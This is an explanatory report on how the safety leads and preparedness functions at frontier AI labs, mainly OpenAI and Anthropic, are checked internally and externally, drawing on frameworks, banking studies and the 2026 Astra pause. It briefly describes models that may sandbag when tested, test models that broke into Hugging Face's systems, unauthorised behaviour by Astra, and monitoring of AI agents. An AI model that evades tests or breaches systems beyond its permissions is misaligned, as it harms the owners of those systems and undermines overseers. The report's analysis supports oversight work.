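# Who checks whether a frontier AI lab's preparedness function is working: internal and external accountability for safety leads

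## What is a preparedness function, and why is it hard to check?

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds frontier models. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, so which models count changes as the technology advances. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier labs.

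Some of the abilities that make frontier AI models useful also make them dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them. Labs therefore employ people to judge how much harm a new model could do and what protections it needs. A "preparedness function" is those people and their procedures, whatever a given lab calls them, and the safety lead is the person in charge. They work under a safety framework, a published policy on which abilities the lab tests for, what safeguards those abilities require, and who decides. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve set out conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, but these counts don't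 measure whether companies follow their policies.

The posts go by different names. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders who review risk findings, and a Head of Preparedness, a job it advertised at $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its separate Preparedness team, but OpenAI denied this to TNW. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 committed the company to maintaining the post, and staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, though Schuett found it mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI ethics principles.

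### From a threat to a recommendation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the work in enough detail to follow it from start to finish, beginning with how threats are identified. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" only if it is on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ability gets full tracking if there is a plausible causal path from it to harm of that size, if tests can measure it, if the tools of 2021 could not have produced the same outcome, and if the harm would be immediate or irreversible. Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. The choice of criteria affects what gets tracked. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research and removed political persuasion from the framework.

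For each area, the staff then set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has a "High" threshold, which calls for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which calls for them during development. A model reaches High in biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human guidance.

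The next step is model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers and sets in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Where it wants more evidence, it adds slower studies, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or work in a biology laboratory. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker might find a way past the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone with better tools may later get more out of it.

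The staff put the results into a Capabilities Report, and the SAG compares them with the thresholds. The group makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement, not a calculation from a formula, and considers how good the tests were. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, reports that the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. In a recent case, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had early evidence that its model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on September 1 that Astra did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

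If a model crosses a threshold, the staff choose safeguards and write a second report on them. They list the ways the harm could occur, match each to a protection (refusals that resist manipulation, monitoring of users, limits on who gets access), and estimate the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or ask for stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, may reject this advice. Safeguards also matter at times other than release, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also covers them during research and the company's own use of a model.

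### Why success is hard to see

A preparedness function is meant to prevent catastrophes, but a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that it is working. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab with a good preparedness function has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lab with a poor one has a 5 percent chance. An observer initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be either kind. Each year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds that the function is good by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. The observer should be 51 percent confident that the function is good after one such year and about 60 percent confident after ten. Reaching 95 percent would take more than seventy years, and the industry changes much faster than that. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major model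 release roughly every 110 days.

Small incidents and near misses are more frequent than catastrophes and so more informative, but the lab is often the first to learn of them, and sometimes the only one. Delays are also hard to evaluate. If a safety lead holds a model back and nothing bad happens, nobody sees what the model would have done if released, so it is hard to tell whether the delay prevented a disaster or was unnecessary.

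The usual remedy is to look at how the work is done instead of waiting for outcomes, but the methods are young. Schuett points out that many of the risks have no precedent, so developers have little historical data and must rely on forecasts, and that their methods look much less sophisticated than those of the nuclear and aviation industries. Schuett also raised the possibility that models might behave differently when they detect a test. By 2025 OpenAI had a research category for this, called "sandbagging", and planned to respond with test methods that overcome it or with cautious upper estimates of the model's true capabilities.

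Secrecy also makes a preparedness function hard to check, though some of it is justified. A full account of how a model helped with each step of making a pathogen would be useful to someone who wanted to make one. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning for major releases, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. Outsiders cannot tell which of these two reasons explains a given redaction.

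A preparedness function is also hard to check because the lab evaluates itself. It picks the threats, sets the thresholds, writes or adopts the tests, runs them, interprets the scores and reports the result. It invites outsiders to test a model when it judges that the release warrants it and when suitable testers are available. OpenAI also reviews the adequacy of its own governance framework at least once a year. Schuett argues that developers should not be able to "grade their own homework", because the people who develop a model often run the evaluations during training, and their incentive to ship it may lead them, consciously or not, to play down a worrying result. A pause would be extremely costly, which gives everyone involved a reason to find the safeguards adequate, even if they are acting in good faith.

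Model testing partly addresses this complaint. Some labs have a separate team test the finished model before release, and METR, Apollo Research and other outside groups have evaluated models from the leading developers. But these tests mostly assess the model. They can reveal that a lab underestimated a dangerous ability, but they provide little evidence of whether the safety lead saw the warning in time or whether anyone above the safety lead took notice. As of late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered the labs' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

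### The principal-agent problem and the three lines

This difficulty is an example of the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf, but the agent knows more about the work and has interests of its own. When a mechanic says a car's brakes need replacing, for example, the owner cannot easily tell whether the advice is good, because the owner lacks the expertise they are paying for.

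Schuett applies the idea to company boards. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but its outside directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The same problem exists elsewhere. Executives depend on the safety lead for an account of the risk, the safety lead depends on researchers for honest test results, and the public depends on the company for nearly all its information. The safety lead's position is awkward because the executives whose plans the function may obstruct usually also control its staff and budget.

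Large companies commonly deal with this through the three lines model, which divides up responsibility for risk. The model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which failures of risk management had helped cause. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how it could work in an AI company. The first line is the researchers and product managers who build the models and have to manage the risks that come with them. The second line is specialists who give the first line expert advice and also monitor and challenge its work. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of management that examines the work of the first two lines and reports directly to the board. External auditors and regulators are outside the three lines. A chief risk officer reports the size of the risk to the board, which relies on the head of internal audit to say how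 far it can trust that figure.

A preparedness team belongs mostly with the overseers in the second line, because it writes the threat models, gathers test results and challenges the builders' view that a model is ready. But its place depends on its duties. Schuett treats a company's lawyers as second line when they only advise, and as first line when they are responsible for compliance. By the same reasoning, a preparedness team that designs the safeguards or makes the release decision is managing part of the risk itself, so someone else needs to check that work. Schuett was also wary of giving the overseeing role to technical safety or governance teams, arguing that they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. Placing a preparedness team in the second line therefore extends the 2022 paper, though this is a natural step now that labs have teams whose stated job is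 to assess severe risk.

The placement shows a gap above the team. From public information, Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function covering these risks. The big technology companies did have internal auditors, but they tended to neglect the dangers AI poses to society. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues were still working out how a lab might set up such a function. They distinguish audits of the model, audits of the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response) and audits of governance, meaning who may decide what and how warnings are passed upward. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because models and the methods of attacking them change quickly. Findings about governance stay current longest and cost least to obtain, yet they saw little sign of any assurance of governance.

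The model is most useful for identifying who checks whom, but it does not ensure that the checks work. Schuett looked for good studies of whether it reduces risk and found none. Some evidence supports internal audit alone. For instance, in a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But that measures perception, in companies quite unlike an AI lab. Critics add that overseers drift towards the outlook of the people they oversee, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show. Internal auditors can also fall under management's influence, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI.

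### Existence, power and judgement

Whether a preparedness function "works" is really three questions, and evidence on one of them often gets passed off as evidence on another.

Public documents such as a safety framework, a named safety lead or a job advertisement give some evidence that a preparedness function exists. A salary of $555,000 shows that OpenAI wanted to fill a post, but not what the holder could stop.

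A preparedness function's power depends on its decision rights, meaning its formal powers to recommend, approve, veto or delay a training run or release, and on whether it has the staff, time and information to use them. Two companies could have identical written policies, but a right to recommend gives the function real power only where executives nearly always follow its advice.

A preparedness function also has to reach sound judgements. A safety lead with a veto can still rely on a bad test or set a threshold in the wrong place, and a team that is right about a model can still be overruled. Judgement is the hardest of the three to check from outside, because a checker needs the underlying evidence and enough expertise to disagree with the people who produced it.

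Executives and the board can check the preparedness function by demanding answers from it, which is internal accountability. External accountability means answering to people the company does not control, especially outside auditors and the state, which can compel disclosure and impose penalties. Employees don't fit neatly into either category. They work for the lab, but they may know things that no auditor or regulator has thought to ask about.

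## What would show that a safety lead has real authority and resources?

A safety lead has power if they can change what the company does and find out in time when a change is needed. Nobody can observe this directly, but there are six signs: decision rights, the reporting line, protection from removal, staff and computing budget, access to information, and a record of refusals or delays. A lab can fake all six, though some are harder to fake than others. Most of the evidence is in records that outsiders cannot see.

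### Six signs, and how a lab could fake them

Decision rights are the easiest to look up, because safety frameworks usually state them. But a lab can weaken a broad right without rewriting it, by controlling which releases it covers. If executives decide what counts as a "major" release, they can avoid a review by calling a new model an update. A partner may also deploy a model before the lab has reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. A checker therefore needs a complete list of releases, including internal and partner ones, and the dated approval for each. With access to both, an auditor could quickly find releases that skipped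 or preceded approval, which would not be possible from the published policy alone.

A safety lead who reports to the head of product depends on the person with the most to lose from a delay. Reporting to the board formally gives the lead a way around that person, but the chief executive's staff may edit the lead's briefings, or the chief executive may sit in on every meeting, so that directors never hear a frank answer. Directors know whether they have met the safety lead alone, and an auditor could confirm it from the minutes.

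Protection from removal depends on who can dismiss the lead. *Corporate governance*, a circular from the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, requires a bank's governing body to appoint and remove the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit itself. But a company can also sideline a lead without dismissing them, by shrinking their team, handing their duties to someone else or offering them a different job. In 2024 OpenAI moved its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to a role in AI reasoning, with safety as a related part of the work, as Rogelberg reported. Such a move could be a demotion, a promotion or an ordinary change of interests, and outsiders would see much the same announcement in each case. The employment contract and the board's minutes would show who could order the move and who did. Long tenure isn't good evidence of protection, because a lead who never objects is also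 unlikely to be removed.

Staff and computing power determine how many tests the preparedness function can run and how closely anyone reads the results. A lab can inflate its safety headcount by including content moderators, and even an honest count means little without the workload. Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check and sends roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Whether Anthropic has enough reviewers depends on how many of the remaining transcripts deserved a human look, which can't be learned from a headcount. Control of the budget also matters, because a lead who has to request chips for each project can lose them just when a disagreement starts. An internal or outside auditor could see all this in payroll records and logs of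 chip use.

A safety lead who is entitled to see every test result may get them only three days before launch, or may get only a summary written by the team that built the model. Computer logs are good evidence of delays, because a checker can compare the date the developers first saw a worrying result with the date the safety lead opened it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators from several outside organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators could then judge whether the internal teams interpret the evidence well, but they might still miss a result that never reached those teams unless they can also search the developers' own records.

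Of the six signs, only a record of refusals or delays shows authority being used, and a long delay is hard to fake. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and error) on its newest models meant for release for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI did this because models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because it had just seen the early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities. In a policy post that also covers Astra, OpenAI wrote that it would slow or stop unsafe work "as we have done before".

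The August pause is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay, but weaker evidence that its safety lead has authority. The chief scientist and the president both announced it, after a breach that had already embarrassed the company. A stronger sign would be a safety lead stopping a launch that the executives still wanted. Labs can also present an ordinary delay as caution, for instance when a data centre opens late. A record with no refusals could mean that developers fix every problem before the formal review, or that the safety lead has given up objecting. To tell these apart, a checker needs a list of disagreements between the lead and the executives, with the outcome of each. If that list exists, executives hold it, but an auditor or regulator might obtain it, and employees may remember cases it leaves out.

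### Do these signs predict anything? Evidence from banks

No comparable data exist for AI labs, so the best evidence comes from banks, many of which had chief risk officers when the financial crisis of 2007–2008 tested them all at the same time. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) hand-collected data on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) organised their risk management. They combined the data into a Risk Management Index, using measures such as the chief risk officer's rank and pay relative to the chief executive's. Relative pay is a useful measure because any bank can grant a title, but few would pay a chief risk officer nearly as much as the chief executive if the role had no real authority.

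Banks with a high index in 2006, before the crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. In the 2013 Journal of Finance version, Ellul and Yerramilli found that these banks also had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during the crisis. Since the index predates the losses, the losses cannot have caused the banks to raise it.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address the objection that cautious banks may simply choose strong risk officers, in which case putting the same officer into a reckless bank would change nothing. They followed banks from 2000 to 2008 using "fixed effects", a method that in effect compares each bank with itself in other years, so caution that never changed could not explain why a bank's risk was lower when its index was higher. They also controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and how closely the chief executive's pay followed performance,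 and allowed for feedback, such as a bank tightening its controls after a bad year. A higher index was still associated with lower risk. In the published version, which covers 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was associated with lower tail risk (exposure to rare but very large losses) and a higher return on assets later.

That answers the simplest form of the objection, but fixed effects don't control for a change in attitude toward risk. A new chairman who dislikes risk might hire a powerful risk officer and, in the same year, tell the traders to cut their positions. The index would rise and risk would fall even if the officer did nothing.

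The second study, *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012), used a sample of up to 372 US banks. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board, rather than to the chief executive, did better in the crisis, as measured by share returns and return on equity (profit relative to the shareholders' stake). But the study compares different banks over a single crisis, so the objection about cautious banks applies more strongly to it. A board that wants to hear from its risk officer in person probably wanted a safer bank to begin with.

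An outsider who only wants to know whether a lab is careful can treat a strong safety lead as a good sign, even if the lab was already careful before appointing one. But a regulator considering whether to require every lab to appoint one needs to know that the appointment itself reduces risk. The requirement would also make a high-ranking safety lead a weaker sign of carefulness, because careless labs would have them too.

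The results also may not carry over to AI labs. Kirschenmann (2011), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, a discussion of the Aebi study at a Helsinki conference, noted that risk management should play a special role in financial firms compared with other firms. Banks also lose money directly on their own bad loans, so a strong risk officer protects shareholders. A catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly hurt people outside the company, which gives its owners less reason to want a safety lead who can say no. The banking evidence makes it more plausible that a safety lead's rank, pay and line to the board are worth looking at, but it can't be used to estimate how much they would reduce risk at OpenAI or Anthropic.

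### The 20 percent that nobody outside could check

OpenAI's best-known promise of safety resources shows how hard a budget is to verify. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to work out within four years how to make AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team did long-term research and did not review releases, so it was not a preparedness function, but it depended on executives for resources in the same way.

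The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Leike had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time.

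A few days after the resignation, six people familiar with the team's work gave Fortune a more detailed account. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. It got a much smaller share in the regular budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget rounds, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

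Five of Kahn's sources thought the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. But another thought the team had lacked compute from the start. The sources agreed that Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence with the executives to get it compute, so the team's budget depended on his standing with them.

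OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, and the sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or equity. The public therefore had only the company's promise and the accounts of six unnamed people, with no document that could show whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

OpenAI's promise was so vague that even the company's own records might not have shown whether it was kept. One of Kahn's sources complained that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could mean 20 percent every year, or 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 and still kept its word by mid-2027.

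The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies have grown fast since. In a hypothetical example, a company has 100 units of compute a year when it makes the promise and 1,000 by the end of the four years. If the promise means 20 percent each year, which is the most generous reading, the safety researchers get 20 units a year, or 2 percent of the company's compute by the end. If it means 5 percent a year, they get 5 units, or half a percent.

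It was also unclear who was supposed to get the compute. The 2023 announcement introduced the team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, so most readers would have taken the compute to be for the team. Further down, OpenAI dedicated it to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected "many teams to contribute". Altman described the commitment more broadly still in August 2024, in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent to safety efforts "across the entire company". Under that wording, work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT could count towards the 20 percent, although the original announcement had treated such work as separate from the new effort.

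Five US senators had already tried to check the promise before Altman wrote. In a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), they asked whether OpenAI planned to honour it and what steps it would take. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), and so avoided the question about the percentage. The letter was only a request, with no penalty for a vague answer.

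The end of the team does not prove that OpenAI's total spending on safety fell. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes argued in 2024 that moving safety researchers into the wider research organisation might help, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building the models may well have more influence on them. But the change also removed the only budget line that anyone could have compared with the promise.

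### What labs publish now

Anthropic has since published such a figure, estimating that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is much better than a promise because it has a date and a stated denominator. It does not mean that Anthropic does less than OpenAI once promised. The 6 percent is a share of research and development compute alone, so if that were half of a company's compute, the share of the total would be 3 percent. A single week may also be unusual, and Anthropic chose which work to count as safety.

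Anthropic warned against reading too much into the compute share. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly measure the overall effort, 凤凰网 reported. Monitoring a huge training run takes a lot of compute, for example, but interviewing staff about an incident takes almost none. A count of safety staff would help measure the work that compute misses, but Anthropic chose to measure only the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of AI agents, and compute.

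Monitoring could also inflate a lab's figure for safety resources. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of whatever it covers. That monitoring may be well worth the money, but under a broad definition such as "safety efforts across the entire company", OpenAI could count all of the added cost towards its old promise without giving safety researchers any more compute.

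Outsiders have tried to estimate safety resources without the labs' help, with limited success. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute five large developers use for research and development and for running their models, but these categories are too broad to separate safety research from other work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measured the share of each company's published research that was about safety. Publication is a poor guide to spending because, as one commenter on it objected, labs rarely publish work that would help others build better frontier models, while many still share their safety work. If a lab publishes all 10 of its safety papers but only 10 of its 90 other papers, safety makes up half of its published research but only a tenth of all its research.

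A better method would be to audit how the company uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all its chip use, recording the chip-hours, type of work, user and model. The company would publish totals by category, and auditors could check them against the database. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, which takes 66 percent of compute in their example of a company that has not slowed down. An error of six percentage points would matter little there, but it could make a 6 percent safety share look like 12 percent or zero. Auditing a safety budget would need finer records and an agreed definition of safety work.

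One proposal from the AI Futures Project, cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), would require minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. In Gan's economic model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. These numbers depend on an assumption about how much an extra chip improves safety, which nobody has measured. If the assumption is roughly right, the risk depends heavily on whether a lab's safety budget really goes to safety research or is other work relabelled as safety.

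### An illustration: two labs with the same policy

Two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, have published identical safety frameworks. Under the framework, the safety lead reviews every major release, may recommend a delay, has access to the board and receives adequate resources. Each lab lists 20 safety staff on its website, made 12 releases last year and announced that it had delayed one model by two weeks for safety reasons. An outsider would have no reason to trust one lab more than the other.

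The table scores what an auditor with full access would find. A 0 means the sign is absent or empty, a 1 means it is partly there, and a 2 means it is solid.

| Sign | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | 1: the lead only recommends, but executives must give the board written reasons for overruling | 0: the lead only recommends, and executives decide which releases are "major" |
| Reporting line | 2: the lead meets the board alone every quarter | 1: the lead meets the board, but the chief executive's office edits the briefing |
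| Protection from removal | 2: only the board can dismiss or reassign the lead | 0: the chief executive can reassign the lead at any time |
| Staff and compute | 2: 20 full-time staff, with compute guaranteed for the year | 1: 20 staff, of whom 14 mostly moderate content, with compute on request |
| Access to information | 2: the lead sees raw test results during training | 0: the lead gets the developers' summary three days before launch |
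| Refusals or delays | 2: executives accepted two of the lead's three recommendations to delay | 0: executives rejected all three |
| Total out of 12 | 11 | 2 |

Birch's executives called four of its 12 releases minor, so the safety lead reviewed eight. The lead objected to three of those, and all three went ahead anyway, whereas Alder's lead won two of three disagreements. Birch could still truthfully announce that it had followed its safety lead's advice in most reviews (five of eight, or 63 percent), because the remaining five releases went ahead with no objection from the lead.

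The totals are only a rough guide, because adding up the scores treats the signs as interchangeable. If Alder gave its safety lead only Birch's late summaries and changed nothing else, its total would fall to 9, which still looks strong. The lead would still have a guaranteed budget and private access to the board, but would have little information to give the board. A very low score on information or decision rights can cancel out high scores elsewhere, so a checker should look at the lowest score before the total.

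The two-week delays that both labs announced also had different causes. At Alder, the safety lead found that a model could help an amateur with a dangerous step in making a pathogen, and the executives reluctantly agreed to wait for better safeguards. At Birch, a shipment of chips arrived late, and the press office attributed the delay to safety testing.

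## Who inside a lab can overrule the safety lead?

At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the safety lead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety lead approve the main risk decisions together, so on paper neither can overrule the other. The boards also have powers, which differ between the companies.

To see how these rules work, suppose that a month before a launch, tests suggest the new model could help an amateur make a known pathogen. The safety lead wants a three-month delay to improve the safeguards, but the chief executive thinks they are already good enough.

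### OpenAI: a group advises and the chief executive decides

OpenAI's decision rules are in an appendix to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 refers to that appendix. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would hear the argument over the pathogen first, and it has considerable power at this stage. Under OpenAI's published rules, the SAG approves the threat models behind the thresholds and can seek opinions from outside experts. It also decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model, which makes it harder for executives to avoid a review by calling a new model an update.

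The SAG could recommend the delay, though under the framework its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. The recommendation would then go to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, who makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

Leadership can even decide without the SAG. The appendix states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot hold up a release by withholding its advice. This rule is defensible, because a committee with only a right to advise could otherwise block a launch by never finishing its review. But the rule also lets the chief executive launch before the advice arrives, and it sets no limit on how often.

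The same leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Members serve one-year terms, which OpenAI says are meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. The terms also mean a member who keeps recommending delays could be gone within a year without anyone dismissing them.

The appendix does not assign the Head of Preparedness a role by title. The SAG oversees the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader", and the Head of Preparedness might sit on the group or chair it, but the published rules don't guarantee either. OpenAI's May 2026 framework lists the Head of Preparedness, the general counsel and the chief information security officer among seven people or bodies who may propose changes to that document, but proposing a rule change would not help with a launch a month away.

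If the chief executive rejected a delay recommended by the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the SAG would have no formal appeal. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require leadership to tell the committee when it overrules the SAG, or to wait for the committee's review before launching. The board might therefore act only after the release, when withdrawing the model would not undo what users had already learned from it.

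Outsiders would probably not find out about the disagreement, because the disclosures OpenAI promises for major releases need not include what the SAG recommended. OpenAI documents the SAG's reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation. An employee could spot an override by comparing that summary with what OpenAI launched. The framework does not commit OpenAI to recording why leadership rejected the advice.

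The May 2026 framework adds some checks without changing who decides. Because it follows legal definitions, it covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement. An investigator could later compare this record with what the company knew at the time. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees these risks for the purposes of EU rules.

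### Astra and the rule to halt

The strictest rule in the framework's 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of any model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard and expected to update the framework before any model became that capable.

Astra reached that point before OpenAI had updated its framework. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed its early evidence about the model and planned to slow its development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, the new version of the framework was still a plan, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some of Astra's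 training and testing was running under the stricter requirements, while "a significant number" of other workloads remained paused.

Whether this satisfied the rule depends on how one reads "halt". OpenAI can argue that it complied, because the halt lasts only until it has specified the safeguards, and it had defined stronger ones for the work it allowed to continue. It also hadn't yet concluded that Astra was Critical. One objection is that the standard should have existed before the model did, as OpenAI itself had expected, because a company that writes the standard during the halt can choose one it already knows how to meet. The framework leaves this judgement to OpenAI. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the SAG asked for the slowdown, because the August post does not identify who recommended it.

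The August measures gave some staff a new power to stop work. A monitoring system now looks for unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour by models in training and testing. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI "expects" those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want the work to continue, whereas before a launch it usually falls on the safety lead. But the power applies to individual experiments, and OpenAI does not require the pause.

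A month later, on September 28, Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI was delaying the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns from its researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

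This is better evidence of the safety staff's influence than the August pause, because the researchers were concerned about the new model itself and prevailed before its release. It doesn't show what would have happened if the chief executive had wanted to launch anyway.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed moving the check earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. That framework would need to name someone who can refuse a training run, since the 2025 appendix deals mainly with deployments.

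### Anthropic: the safety lead shares the decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current as of December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's safety lead, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), has much more formal power than OpenAI's Head of Preparedness.

Anthropic makes its main decisions about risk through its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff look for gaps and weak methods. The company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then approve the report and, in Anthropic's words, "make the ultimate determination" about the risk assessment and any resulting development or deployment plans.

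In the pathogen disagreement, the RSO could refuse to approve the plan. The policy has no procedure for breaking a tie, so on a literal reading the refusal would block the plan. The RSO also approves relevant development and deployment decisions and interprets the policy, which supports this reading. Another of the RSO's duties is to review major contracts, such as partnerships to deploy a model. That could help prevent releases like Microsoft's reported release of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it.

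But a chief executive who can replace the RSO could get around this veto by getting the approval from a successor. The policy describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" and has no rule about who appoints or removes them. A Swiss rule for banks leaves the removal of the chief risk officer to the governing body. A similar rule for the RSO would make the veto harder to get around.

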